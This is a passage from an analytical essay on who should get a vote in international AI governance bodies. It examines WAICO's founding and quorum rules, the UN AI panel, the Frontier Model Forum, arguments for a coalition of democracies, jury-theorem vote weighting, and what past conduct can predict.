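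More governments followed within weeks. Dominica signed on 30 July and seven others the next day, including Vietnam, Tanzania, Iran and Sudan, according to Yicai's *More Countries Sign the Agreement Establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Several of them signed through their ambassadors in Beijing.

Signing and ratifying the agreement are separate steps. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. *Foreign Ministry: More Countries Welcome to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization* (Cao and Sun, 2026), also published by Xinhua, quotes Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, as saying three days later that China had been the first country to ratify and that 38 countries had become founding members. Those 38 countries had not necessarily all ratified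 the agreement.

WAICO's founders do not seem to have faced any test of conduct. Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021, was among the first signatories, and Sudan signed during a civil war. A serious review of conduct would probably have excluded at least one of them. But founders often avoid the tests that later applicants face, as they did at the UN and in the Antarctic Treaty. WAICO's treatment of its founders is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat later applicants, although Guo said China hoped more countries would join.

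Unlike in the Global Partnership, one member cannot block a Council decision indefinitely. Article 7 of the agreement requires at least two-thirds of all members to be present at the Council's plenary sessions, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. The Council tries to decide by consensus, but if every effort fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough.

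Under Article 15, however, the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. WAICO could therefore start work with three members while dozens of other signatories are still completing their own procedures. The number of votes needed would then be very small:

| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
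| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras gives the figure for 29 members as 13, but 13 out of 20 is just under two-thirds.

In a Council of three members, China and one other state could pass any decision that Article 7 covers. This could matter a good deal for membership, because the first states to ratify may write the Council's rules of procedure, which Magliveras presumes will settle various arrangements that the agreement leaves open. A signatory worried about the rules therefore has a reason to ratify quickly.

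WAICO's planned work doesn't seem to require much screening of members. Its main functions are harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a regional body for communications authorities, mostly in former Soviet states. Guo also emphasised practical cooperation and helping countries of the Global South to build their own capacity. If WAICO's purpose is to spread access to AI, excluding a country with no AI industry for lack of a record would defeat that purpose, because such countries are among the intended beneficiaries.

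António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, argued more broadly for open membership at the opening of the Shanghai conference. He said that neither a few countries nor a few companies should govern AI, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO is still far from that. None of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States, was among the first 37 signatories, presumably because they chose to stay out.

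### A comparison of fifteen entry rules

The study by Guey and colleagues was an attempt to work out where WAICO would fit among existing institutions. They chose fifteen prominent cases to represent Western and like-minded bodies, universal bodies, regional strategies from the Global South and initiatives led by China. Working from public documents, they recorded the entry rule of each and scored its emphasis on seven families of principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each family. They combined five of these scores into an index:

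orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Scores range from −2, for a body that puts full emphasis on rights and safety and none on the other three principles, to +3 for the reverse. WAICO scored +2, the Global Partnership −1 and the EU's AI Act −2. The researchers also rated how broad each membership was, from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for universal membership.

Entry rules correlated with orientation. The four bodies with a values test all scored −1 or lower, while the four open to every state all scored 0 or higher. On the researchers' chart, only WAICO and a Chinese declaration from 2023 combined universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. The researchers concluded that no established organisation occupied the position China intended for WAICO. The pattern makes some sense, because an organisation that distributes training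 and technology benefits from many members, while countries writing rules about rights may prefer partners who already agree with them.

But the evidence for this pattern is limited. The sample has only fifteen cases, while an earlier study found more than a hundred institutions in the field. The researchers also chose the cases to represent political blocs, which makes a link between membership rules and political orientation more likely to appear. The claim that WAICO's position is empty also depends on small differences in scoring. The AI ethics recommendation from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, is open to all and scored +1, only half a point below the Chinese declaration. The researchers place it near the centre, but judging one principle differently could have given it the same score as the declaration. They acknowledge that other readers might score cases differently,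 and they did not formally test whether independent coders would agree.

The entry categories have problems too. The method section lists four kinds of entry rule, but the results add a fifth, "club", for the BRICS statement on AI (BRICS is a group of large emerging economies) and the declarations from two AI summits. The researchers classed the OECD principles as a capability test, even though the Global Partnership uses adherence to the same principles as evidence of shared values. They also coded the Global Partnership from its 2020 founding statement, so its current requirement of a proactive role did not affect the result.

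Guey and colleagues class the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* as having a values test, and in practice it is also a club with consensus admission. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg and is separate from the European Union. The convention's preamble supports extending cooperation to other states that share the same values. Any state in the world may join if the signatories approve unanimously, according to a summary on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, so the members decide case by case what sharing their values means. States that join must comply with the convention, which gives them legal duties that most of the other AI bodies don't impose.

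The most obvious limitation is that the researchers coded WAICO from China's proposal, a month before anyone signed the agreement. They recognised this and published predictions others could check, including that most members would be developing countries absent from Western-led bodies and that few would also belong to the Global Partnership.

Both predictions have held up so far. *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, an article on the car and technology site Supercar Blondie, lists all of the first 29 signatories. The site is an unlikely source, but its list matches the regional totals in the Reuters report. Of the 29, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership, and none of the eight countries that signed at the end of July are members.

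The researchers gave WAICO 1 out of 5 for institutional development, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, but that score is already out of date. The agreement provides at least a charter and voting rules, and the founding members are now known, so WAICO would probably score 3 or more even before it begins work. The researchers' third prediction was that the founding arrangements would impose no political condition on members. The range of governments that signed supports this, although the real test will come when a country that some members dislike asks to join.

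### The UN's experts and its open meeting

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its resolution, *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), gives them very different forms of membership.

The UN's AI panel has forty experts, who serve as individuals for three years. The secretary-general recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. Selection is based mainly on expertise, but also on regional and gender balance. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first forty members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

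Choosing individuals avoids some of the difficulty of judging a state. An AI researcher from Bresk could join the panel on the strength of her own work, even if her government had hidden every accident for a decade. But she might find it hard to discuss those accidents frankly if the same government paid for her laboratory. Panel members must disclose conflicts of interest, which helps others interpret what they say but doesn't remove the pressure.

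The panel assesses evidence about AI's opportunities, risks and effects and produces an annual report. The report is meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so the experts can say that a kind of model is dangerous but cannot ban it. This limited role makes choosing the experts less risky than choosing voting members for a body that licenses training runs. But governments may rely on the panel's account of the evidence, so a biased panel could mislead them.

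Companies, researchers and civil society take part in the Global Dialogue alongside the UN's member states. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet next in New York in 2027. Governments use it to share experience and discuss cooperation, and its chairs summarise the discussion afterwards. Dunmere could speak there on the same terms as Aldany, but neither could vote on whether a particular model was safe enough to build.

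### Groups for those who build and test AI

Government institutes that test AI models have their own, smaller network. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

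The network appears to have no formal entry test. Australia and Kenya became founding members before either had an established safety institute, although technical capability would be a natural requirement. Guey and colleagues class the network as having a values test and give it the narrowest membership of their fifteen cases. Kenya fits that classification slightly less well because it has also signed the WAICO agreement. China is not among the ten founders, although it has far more experience of building advanced models than most of them.

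Members of the network exchange methods and run joint tests, but the network cannot keep a model off the market. Its tests could still produce useful evidence for a future track-record test. When several institutes examine the same model, each can see whether the others report their methods clearly and whether their results are reliable. A record of careful testing would be more relevant to decisions about training runs than summit attendance.

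The United States and China hold separate talks on AI. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular exchange it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In its own statement, China called the exchange the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". There is no application procedure, and the two governments take part because they lead in the technology. Each can refuse any proposal, and other countries have no formal say.

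A track-record test would make little sense for an incident channel, which two rival governments would use to ask each other urgent questions about an AI system that is behaving strangely. They need the channel most when neither trusts the other to volunteer the information. That need would not justify giving both governments a vote on decisions that affect other countries' safety.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body, so it assesses companies' records when admitting members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The membership criteria published at its launch require a company to develop and deploy frontier models, demonstrate a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to contribute to joint projects. The Forum defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models.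 If applied literally, this capability test would exclude a company that fell behind its competitors, even if it had previously qualified.

The safety criterion resembles the Global Partnership's requirement of a proactive role. The original criteria mention both technical and institutional approaches, so a company could cite safety research, a policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, or staff with the authority to delay a release. Such measures are evidence of commitment, but they don't show whether managers follow the policy when a competitor is about to release a better model. To judge that, the existing members would need to know which releases the company had delayed and which accidents it had reported, and much of this information is commercially sensitive.

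Members of the Frontier Model Forum work together on safety research and testing practices, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. A company's record of handling secrets could matter as much for membership as its safety record, because a careless member could leak a method for bypassing another company's safeguards. The Forum does not license models, so a developer it turned away could keep building them, but without the warnings that members share.

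## Are some actors morally more reliable, and does that earn them a larger say?

A detailed argument for giving more reliable states a larger say comes from debates about war. The UN Security Council failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, and five years later NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Council's approval. Scholars then asked which other states, if any, could authorise force when the Council would not. Some proposed the established democracies, citing their comparative moral reliability. This argument requires only that democracies be better judges of when to intervene than the alternatives, even if they are not good ones.

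### The case for a coalition of democracies

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a coalition of democracies that could consider military action against threats that are not yet imminent. A state that wanted to attack would first make a contract with a diverse group of other states, present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial review afterwards. Depending on the findings, either the states that had intervened or those that had opposed the action would face sanctions. The contract could require a powerful state to deposit money in advance to make sure it paid any compensation it owed. The state could take its case to the coalition only if the Council blocked the action.

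In 2011 Buchanan and Keohane, in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, returned to the idea, this time with humanitarian emergencies and violent coups in mind. The case for the coalition has six steps:

1. The Security Council sometimes fails to authorise justified interventions against genocide and similar crimes, and its members' vetoes make reform unlikely.
2. If an institution keeps failing at one of its main purposes, obstructs others and is unlikely to improve, others may try to build a better one, as long as it has a reasonable chance of working and the attempt is not too risky.
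3. Established liberal democracies have a relatively strong commitment to human rights, which their constitutions and political cultures support.
4. They are also better informed, because they have free media, organised activists and ways of holding leaders to account.
5. A coalition of these democracies would therefore be a relatively reliable judge of when to intervene.
6. So the coalition may authorise force when the Council fails to act.

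Buchanan and Keohane defend the first two steps and agree that democracies are more committed to rights, but they are sceptical about the last step.

The third and fourth steps are independent, and the coalition needs both. A government with admirable aims can attack the wrong country because its intelligence is poor, and a well-informed government can see a massacre coming and decide it isn't worth stopping.

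The Iraq war casts some doubt on the fourth step. In 2003 the United States and the United Kingdom, both with free media and regular elections, invaded Iraq to destroy weapons that turned out not to exist. *The Preventive Use of Force* points out in a note that nine months later, the United States arguably hadn't even shown that it had good reason to believe the weapons existed. France and Germany opposed the invasion, so democracies don't all make the same mistakes. But democratic institutions exposed this mistake only after the war had begun.

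### Two objections from Buchanan and Keohane

One objection is that elections make leaders answer to their own citizens and not to foreigners. Buchanan and Keohane argue that democratic governments may therefore underestimate how much an intervention will harm the people it is supposed to help. These governments may also pursue their own geopolitical interests and describe this as humanitarian concern, perhaps sincerely.

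This objection applies to some AI risks more than others. If a training run could produce a system that escapes human control everywhere, voters in the country that builds it are also in danger, so their government has a reason to be careful on everyone's behalf. If the likely harm comes from a cyberweapon used abroad, the government may have less reason to be careful, because its own voters may be quite safe and the foreigners at risk cannot vote there.

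Buchanan and Keohane try to meet the objection by adding accountability. The coalition could act only after the Council had failed to, and only against massive violations of the most basic rights. States with doubts could question those in favour of intervening. After an intervention, an independent body would have free access to the country and would compare its findings with the intervening states' claims.

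Their other objection relies on the difference between normative legitimacy, which is having the right to make rules, and sociological legitimacy, which is being widely believed to have that right. If an institution has the right, states have a reason to follow its rules simply because it made them. Researchers can measure the belief with surveys and by observing behaviour, but whether the right exists is a moral question. The belief can be mistaken. An institution may be trusted more than it deserves because it hides damaging facts about itself, and a good one can lose support because of false rumours.

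Buchanan and Keohane set a standard for normative legitimacy lower than full justice. An institution must not persist in serious violations of basic human rights, its conduct must not be grossly at odds with its stated goals and procedures, and it must provide benefits unavailable without it. It should also supply reliable information, be open enough for others to hold it to account, and be able to revise its goals. Reliable members would help with most of this, but the standard doesn't require an institution to have the most reliable members available. Buchanan and Keohane judge the Security Council legitimate on balance, despite its secret negotiations and a veto for which they see no compelling moral justification. They deny, however, that only the Council may authorise intervention.

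A democratic coalition would struggle to be widely seen as legitimate. If its entry test were strict enough to support the claim that its members are morally more reliable, it would exclude China and Russia, which might well see the coalition as a military alliance against them. The "concert of democracies", a prominent version proposed by John Ikenberry, Anne-Marie Slaughter and others in 2006, made that reaction more likely because its members would have promised not to use force against one another. Either Buchanan or Keohane attended meetings in Shanghai and Beijing where the Chinese participants treated the idea as entirely unacceptable.

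Excluded states could refuse to let the coalition's forces cross their airspace, form alliances of their own, or stop cooperating on trade and climate change. Buchanan and Keohane conclude that the expected improvement in decisions is too small to justify these risks. They could be right even if democracies are the better judges, because good judgement is of limited use to a body that others won't work with. The same reasoning applies to an AI body that leaves out a leading developer, though the risks would be different.

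They prefer what they call a precommitment regime. An elected government would authorise certain states in advance to intervene if, for example, the army overthrew it. The government could cancel the agreement at any time, and nine of the Security Council's fifteen members could void it, with no member holding a veto. The intervening states would get their authority from the country at risk, so nobody would need a general ranking of states. Similarly, Dunmere, the small state in the hypothetical AI body, could choose a country it trusted to examine confidential files on its behalf. Letting each country choose would not settle who should vote on a training run that endangers a hundred countries, since those countries would probably make different choices.

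### Lee's critique and the reply

The philosopher Steven Lee objected to the 2004 proposal on other grounds. In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), he argued that anyone defending a preventive attack must show why a target whose aggression is only expected is morally liable to attack. In his view, Buchanan and Keohane had not done so. Their reply, *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), aimed to show that preventive force could be justified if the decision came from an appropriate institutional process. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether a good procedure can justify attacking a state that has not yet attacked anyone. If Lee is right, having unusually reliable states follow the procedure does little to justify such an attack.

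Lee's objection in *Preventive Intervention* (2007) has less force against membership rules, because losing a vote is much less serious than being invaded. But part of his reasoning still applies. He points out that the law punishes an attempted crime only once the person has taken some action towards it, partly because people can change their minds. Excluding a state because governments of its type tend to behave badly holds it responsible for something it may never do. A track-record test is at least based on the state's past conduct.

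Lee also doubted that states judge their opponents well. They tend to assume that a rival has hostile intentions, and they try to eliminate every threat to their security. Lee argued in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11* that requiring an international body's permission would not solve this problem, because the decision would still depend on controversial judgements that are prone to bias.

This suggests that reliability depends partly on whom a decision is about. Aldany might be reliable when it judges Cassia's training runs but not when it judges those of its own rival, Bresk. A body that governs AI could bar rivals from voting on each other's runs without ranking them. Unfortunately, this rule would exclude Aldany, which may be the only other member that understands what Bresk is building.

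### The "standard of civilisation"

In the nineteenth century, European governments and lawyers treated only states they considered civilised as full members of international society. They expected such a state to have an organised government, recognisably European courts, and laws that protected foreigners and their property. European governments imposed unequal treaties on many other states, including China, Siam and Japan. Under these treaties, a European accused of a crime in one of these countries usually faced his own country's consul instead of a local judge.

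Some critics charge that giving liberal states special rights revives this standard, and Japan's experience shows why the charge is serious. After accepting unequal treaties in the 1850s, Japan rewrote its laws along European lines, and consular courts ended there in 1899. Its military victories over China and Russia probably did at least as much for its standing. The Japanese writer Okakura Kakuzō complained in 1906 that Westerners had thought his country barbarous while it was at peace and civilised once it began killing people in Manchuria. The powers that set the standard did not apply it carefully to themselves. Belgium's king ran the Congo through forced labour on a horrifying scale, and an honest test of conduct would have excluded him long before it excluded Japan.

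Supporters of a democratic coalition can reply that their criteria, such as free elections and independent courts, have nothing to do with race. Many countries outside Europe and North America meet them, and people under autocracies have often risked their lives to demand free elections and independent courts. I think this answers the claim that any ranking of governments must be colonial in spirit. The reply is less convincing when the top-ranked states also write the criteria and decide who meets them, because the excluded states then cannot hold the judges to the same criteria. A track-record test would have the same problem if its judges counted only other states' offences.

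### Regime type and record

A rule that admits only democracies is a values test, even if its purpose is to find reliable members. It predicts how a state will behave from how states of its kind behave on average. Suppose democracies make the right decision 75 per cent of the time on average and other states 60 per cent. Individual states will differ from these averages, so the rule may admit a democracy that is right 55 per cent of the time and exclude an autocracy that is right 80 per cent. A long enough record of each state's decisions could reveal both mistakes.

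Now suppose that Aldany, which published its AI accidents, is a one-party state, while Bresk, which hid its own, holds free elections. The democracy rule admits Bresk and rejects Aldany, even though the two states' conduct so far favors Aldany. The rule's defenders could reasonably say that Bresk's press will eventually uncover the accidents and that Aldany's rulers could end their openness at any time, but both points are predictions.

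The advantage of free media also depends on the subject. Reporters can learn about a massacre from refugees, aid workers and satellite images. They find it harder to learn what happened during an AI training run inside a company, whatever the country's political system. Democracies have other ways to get this information, such as parliamentary inquiries and legal protection for employees who speak out. Still, the fourth step of the argument seems weaker for AI than for humanitarian emergencies.

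Regime type is useful when there is little other evidence. Cassia has almost no record with AI, but scholars publish measures of how democratic each country is, and Buchanan and Keohane suggest that the Security Council could use such measures to decide whether a precommitment agreement should remain valid. A car insurer first judges a new driver by the average for drivers of that age, then gives the driver's own claims more weight as the years pass. An AI body could likewise start with regime type and give a country's own conduct more weight as its record grows, although a responsible country with a short record might resent being judged by the conduct of similar regimes.

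The reviews that Buchanan and Keohane want after each intervention could also help to replace regime type with track record as the test for membership. An independent body that repeatedly compared governments' claims with the facts would gradually show whose claims were accurate.

### Democracies and powerful AI

Some advocates have extended the idea of a democratic coalition beyond war. The Global Democracy Coalition's *A World Security Community of democratic nations* focuses on political violence but also discusses other global catastrophic risks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier AI developer Anthropic, has put forward a prominent version for AI.

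In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear lead in powerful AI. It would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly and limit its adversaries' access to advanced chips. It would then use AI to gain military superiority, while sharing the benefits with countries that supported its strategy. He hoped that even its adversaries would eventually find it better to accept this offer than to compete.

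Amodei's argument relies more on the third step than on the fourth. He worries that autocracies would use powerful AI to oppress their own people and dominate others, and he expects democracies to use it better. This claim about aims doesn't imply that democracies are better at judging whether a training run is safe.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, replied later that year in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that a race would be self-defeating because developers were closer to building AI that outperforms humans than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, the winning country's values hardly matter, because no one would control the result. A country's willingness to stop when its systems are unsafe would matter more, and a race gives every participant a reason not to stop.

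In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei still wanted democracies to stay ahead of autocracies, but he paid more attention to how democracies could abuse AI. Governments normally need many people to cooperate to turn their security forces on their own population. AI tools need far fewer operators, so a government could get around that safeguard. Amodei added that such safeguards were already eroding in some democracies, and he listed AI companies among the possible dangers.

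If democracies are reliable because of the checks on their leaders, and AI weakens those checks, then being a democracy today will be weaker evidence of how a state will behave as AI becomes more powerful. Amodei also runs an American company that would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors. His argument may still be correct, but a state that the coalition left out would have good reason to want someone else to assess the argument.

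### What the jury theorem implies

If some states are more reliable than others, whether they should have more votes is partly a mathematical question. The usual starting point is a theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. It applies to a group with an odd number of members choosing between two options, one of which is right. All the members want the right option, each has the same chance of choosing it, somewhere between 50 and 100 per cent, and they make their errors independently. Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

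A larger group can make up for its members' lower reliability. In a hypothetical body of three members who are each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. If members are each right only 65 per cent of the time, a majority of nine is right about 83 per cent of the time, but a majority of seventeen does slightly better than the original three, and a majority of twenty-five is right about 94 per cent of the time.

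A body can also combine the two groups. In 1982 the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed how much weight each vote should get. If a member is right with probability p, the best weight is

log(p/(1−p))

Suppose a run is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before anyone votes. A member who is right 80 per cent of the time votes "safe" four times as often when the run is safe as when it is dangerous, so its "safe" vote multiplies the odds of safety by 4 (0.8/0.2). The same vote from a member who is right 65 per cent of the time multiplies them by about 1.9. Taking logarithms turns these multipliers into weights that the body can add up on each side.

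| Chance of being right | Weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 65% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 40% | −0.41 |

A member who does better than chance gets a positive weight, so under these assumptions the body should count its vote for less but should not exclude it. The invented groups of three and nine show the difference:

| Who votes | Rule | Chance that the decision is right |
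|---|---|---|
| The three at 80% | Majority | 90% |
| The nine at 65% | Majority | 83% |
| All twelve | One vote each, with a coin toss for ties | 91% |
| All twelve | Best weights | 93% |

In this example, weighting beats excluding the nine by almost four percentage points. Even giving everyone an equal vote does slightly better than letting the three decide alone.

Less reliable members can also help when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose that approving a dangerous run is twenty times as bad as blocking a safe one. The body should approve a run only if the odds that it is safe are better than 20 to 1. If two of the three better judges approve and the third objects, the odds are 4 to 1, and the body should block the run. But if six of the nine less reliable members also approve, the odds rise to about 26 to 1, and the body can approve it. Without those nine, the body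 would have to block every run on which the three disagreed, including many safe ones.

A positive weight does not always give a member any influence, however. If one member is right 90 per cent of the time and two others are each right 60 per cent of the time, the best weighting gives the two a combined weight of 0.81 against 2.20 for the first. All three vote, but the two can never change the outcome, so the effect is the same as excluding them. With equal votes, the group would be right only 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if the best member decided alone.

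The formula gives a negative weight to a member who does worse than chance. Applied literally, it would make that member's approval a reason for the body to refuse. No state would accept this, and a state that knew the rule could vote against what it wanted, so zero is probably the lowest practical weight.

All of this assumes the body knows how reliable each member is. A real body would have to estimate that, and how well it could do so from past conduct is a separate question.

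### Shared mistakes and different aims

The advantage of a large group depends heavily on its members making errors independently. Suppose that twenty-five members are each right 65 per cent of the time, as before, but all rely on the same safety test. In one case out of five, the test is misleading and every member gets the answer wrong. In the other cases, each member is right about 81 per cent of the time, which keeps their individual accuracy at 65 per cent overall. A majority is now right only about 80 per cent of the time instead of 94, and adding more members hardly helps because they would all rely on the same test.

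A group of similar countries may be less reliable than its members' individual records suggest, because they can make the same mistakes. Close allies share intelligence, read the same research and sometimes buy AI systems from the same companies. Three members who always make the same mistakes should together have the weight of one. A country with different sources may add more to the decision than another ally with a better record. This is an argument for including some non-democracies, though not if they all repeat what one powerful neighbour tells them.

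Conflicting aims are a bigger problem, since the theorem assumes that everyone is trying to find the same right answer. Suppose that three leading AI states decide by majority on a run that would make them rich but expose everyone else to an unacceptable danger. If each state judges its own interest correctly 90 per cent of the time and votes accordingly, they will approve the run about 97 per cent of the time, and everyone else would be safer if the states were worse at judging their own interests.

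A formula that rewards accuracy cannot correct this, because the states are accurate about the wrong question. Buchanan and Keohane's first objection applies here too, since elections can make a government very good at serving its voters without making it care about anyone else. An AI body would need to know whether a state had ever accepted a real loss to protect foreigners, such as by delaying a profitable model because of a risk abroad. Few states are likely to have such a record.

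### Whether better judgement gives a right to decide

Even a state that judges well and means well may not be entitled to more votes. The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than others does not by itself give anyone authority over them. A doctor may know what a patient should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to control his diet. John Stuart Mill held a version of the opposite view in 1861, when he proposed extra votes for educated people. Most democracies have since rejected such schemes.

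The philosopher Jason Brennan makes the best case on the other side, arguing that people have a right not to have important decisions imposed on them by incompetent or careless decision-makers. A defendant can reasonably object to a jury that ignored the evidence, even if every juror had an equal right to serve. Similarly, the people of Dunmere could object if a state with a long history of ignoring warnings cast the deciding vote for a run that endangered them.

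These views conflict less than they seem to. Brennan's argument gives a body reason to restrict votes in favour of a dangerous run, because those votes expose other people to the risk, but much less reason to stop a state with a poor record from voting against it. An AI body could therefore require a good record only for votes to approve a run and let every member vote to block one. A careless or hostile member could then help to block safe and valuable runs, so the body would have to decide how many objections are enough to block a run.

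## Does past conduct predict future conduct?

A track-record test assumes that states and companies will keep behaving roughly as they have so far. This is often true of routine conduct, but it is much harder to establish for the rare decisions that matter most to a body overseeing a dangerous technology, because most actors have made very few of them.

### What a clean record can prove

Take a state that has worked with a dangerous technology for n years without a disaster. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that its chance of a disaster is the same every year, p, and that one year's luck doesn't affect the next. The chance of n clean years in a row is then (1−p)^n. By the usual 95 per cent standard, statisticians rule out only those values of p that would make such a record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value they can't rule out is

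p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Years without a disaster | Highest yearly risk still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

A state with a yearly risk of 63 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of a clean year and about a 5 per cent chance of three in a row. Three clean years do very little to show that a state's risk is far lower than 63 per cent, though few people would guess that it is so high, and a look at the state's laboratories may suggest that it is far lower. Ruling out a yearly risk above 1 per cent takes almost 300 clean years, far longer than any state has had nuclear reactors or AI.

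A clean record is only a weak guide to which applicants are careful. Suppose that half of all applicants are careful, with a 1 per cent risk of an incident each year, and half are careless, with a 5 per cent risk (these figures are invented). After ten clean years, the chance that an applicant is careful rises from 50 per cent to 60 per cent. After thirty, it is 78 per cent, so if a committee admitted every applicant with such a record, more than one in five of those admitted would be careless.

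The risk may change over time. Thirty safe years with one pathogen are some evidence about the thirty-first, but a company's safe years with weak AI models are much weaker evidence about how safely it will handle its first model that can break into a power company's computers.

### Learning from smaller things

Disasters are too rare to learn much from, so a track-record test has to rely on things that happen often, such as whether a state files its reports on time, lets inspectors in, corrects the faults they find and keeps its smaller promises.

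When states repeat an action often, evidence about their conduct builds up quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all states are diligent and file 95 per cent of their monthly reports on time, while the other half are lax and file 80 per cent on time. A state that files 23 of 24 reports on time over two years then has a 93 per cent chance of being diligent.

But an AI body mainly wants to know whether the state will be careful with a dangerous training run. If four in five diligent reporters are careful with such runs and only one in five lax reporters is, the chance that the state is careful, given the same 23 reports, is 76 per cent. Further reports could not raise it above 80 per cent. If diligent reporters are no more careful than lax ones, the reports are no evidence of whether the state will be careful.

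Two accidents involving the oil company BP show that a good record on personal injuries can be a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. BP's refinery in Texas City exploded in 2005, killing fifteen people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found in 2007 that BP had treated improving personal injury rates as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar accidents, which have different causes from explosions. In April 2010, managers visited the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. The rig exploded that day, killing eleven people.

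A committee should look for lower-stakes conduct that has the same causes as the disaster it fears. For AI, that might include whether a developer stops a small training run when a safety test gives a worrying result, or whether its models stay inside the systems where it tests them. Punctual reports are weaker evidence, partly because any state that wants a vote can produce them with little effort. Delaying a profitable model is harder to fake. Actors may also report fewer faults if each one counts against them.

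### How organisations choose their members

Governments already seem to believe that a state's record helps predict its conduct. In *Screening Out Risk* (2015), Donno, Metzger and Russett studied membership in intergovernmental organisations between 1951 and 2000 and found that states posing a greater security risk were less likely to be members. Organisations with a security mandate or strong institutions were particularly selective.

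Some researchers also credit these kinds of organisation with keeping peace among their members. The admission process may explain part of that peace, since an organisation that turns away aggressive states will have peaceful members even if membership changes nobody's behaviour.

Existing members do screen candidates, but that doesn't mean they screen well. *UN Security Council membership* (2023), a study of the Council's temporary seats, found that states start fewer conflicts while they hold a seat and are also less often the target of one. It argues that the great powers protect elected members, and that both the great powers and the General Assembly prefer peaceful countries for these seats. If that preference explains why members start fewer conflicts, past peacefulness did predict peacefulness in office. But a state might instead hold back during its two-year term because others are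 watching, in which case its earlier record would explain very little.

### The dispute over Article VIII

Political scientists have tried hardest to separate these explanations in a dispute about currency rules. A member of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that accepts Article VIII of the Fund's founding treaty promises not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. The IMF doesn't directly reward members for accepting or punish them for refusing. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that states that had accepted were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than comparable states that had not. She argued that the promise itself deterred governments from imposing restrictions, because breaking it would damage their reputation with investors.

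Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used Simmons's data on up to 133 states from 1967 to 1997 to ask whether the states that signed already intended to comply. Signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 per cent. But much of the signatories' improvement came before they signed, with the share restricting payments falling from 70 to 31 per cent over roughly the four years beforehand. Even long before that, these states restricted payments less than states that never signed. IMF staff contributed to the pattern because they usually urged a government to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions.

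Some reasons for signing, such as a government's sincere belief in open markets, are hard to measure. Von Stein's model therefore estimated the decisions to sign and to restrict payments together, and allowed their unmeasured causes to overlap. By her estimate, this overlap accounted for between 31 and 95 per cent of the apparent effect of signing. Signing still made a state 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the first year after it had lifted its restrictions, but made almost no difference after that. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because the effort needed to qualify deters governments that don't mean to comply.

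Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), arguing that a treaty can attract willing states and also hold them to their word later, when unexpected trouble tempts them to break it. They also found that one variable in von Stein's model identified signatories perfectly, which makes such a model's estimates unreliable. When they changed one modelling choice at a time, allowing for selection lowered the estimated effect only from about 14 percentage points to 10 for states that had restricted payments the year before. Most of the gap between von Stein's result and the original one came from other technical choices.

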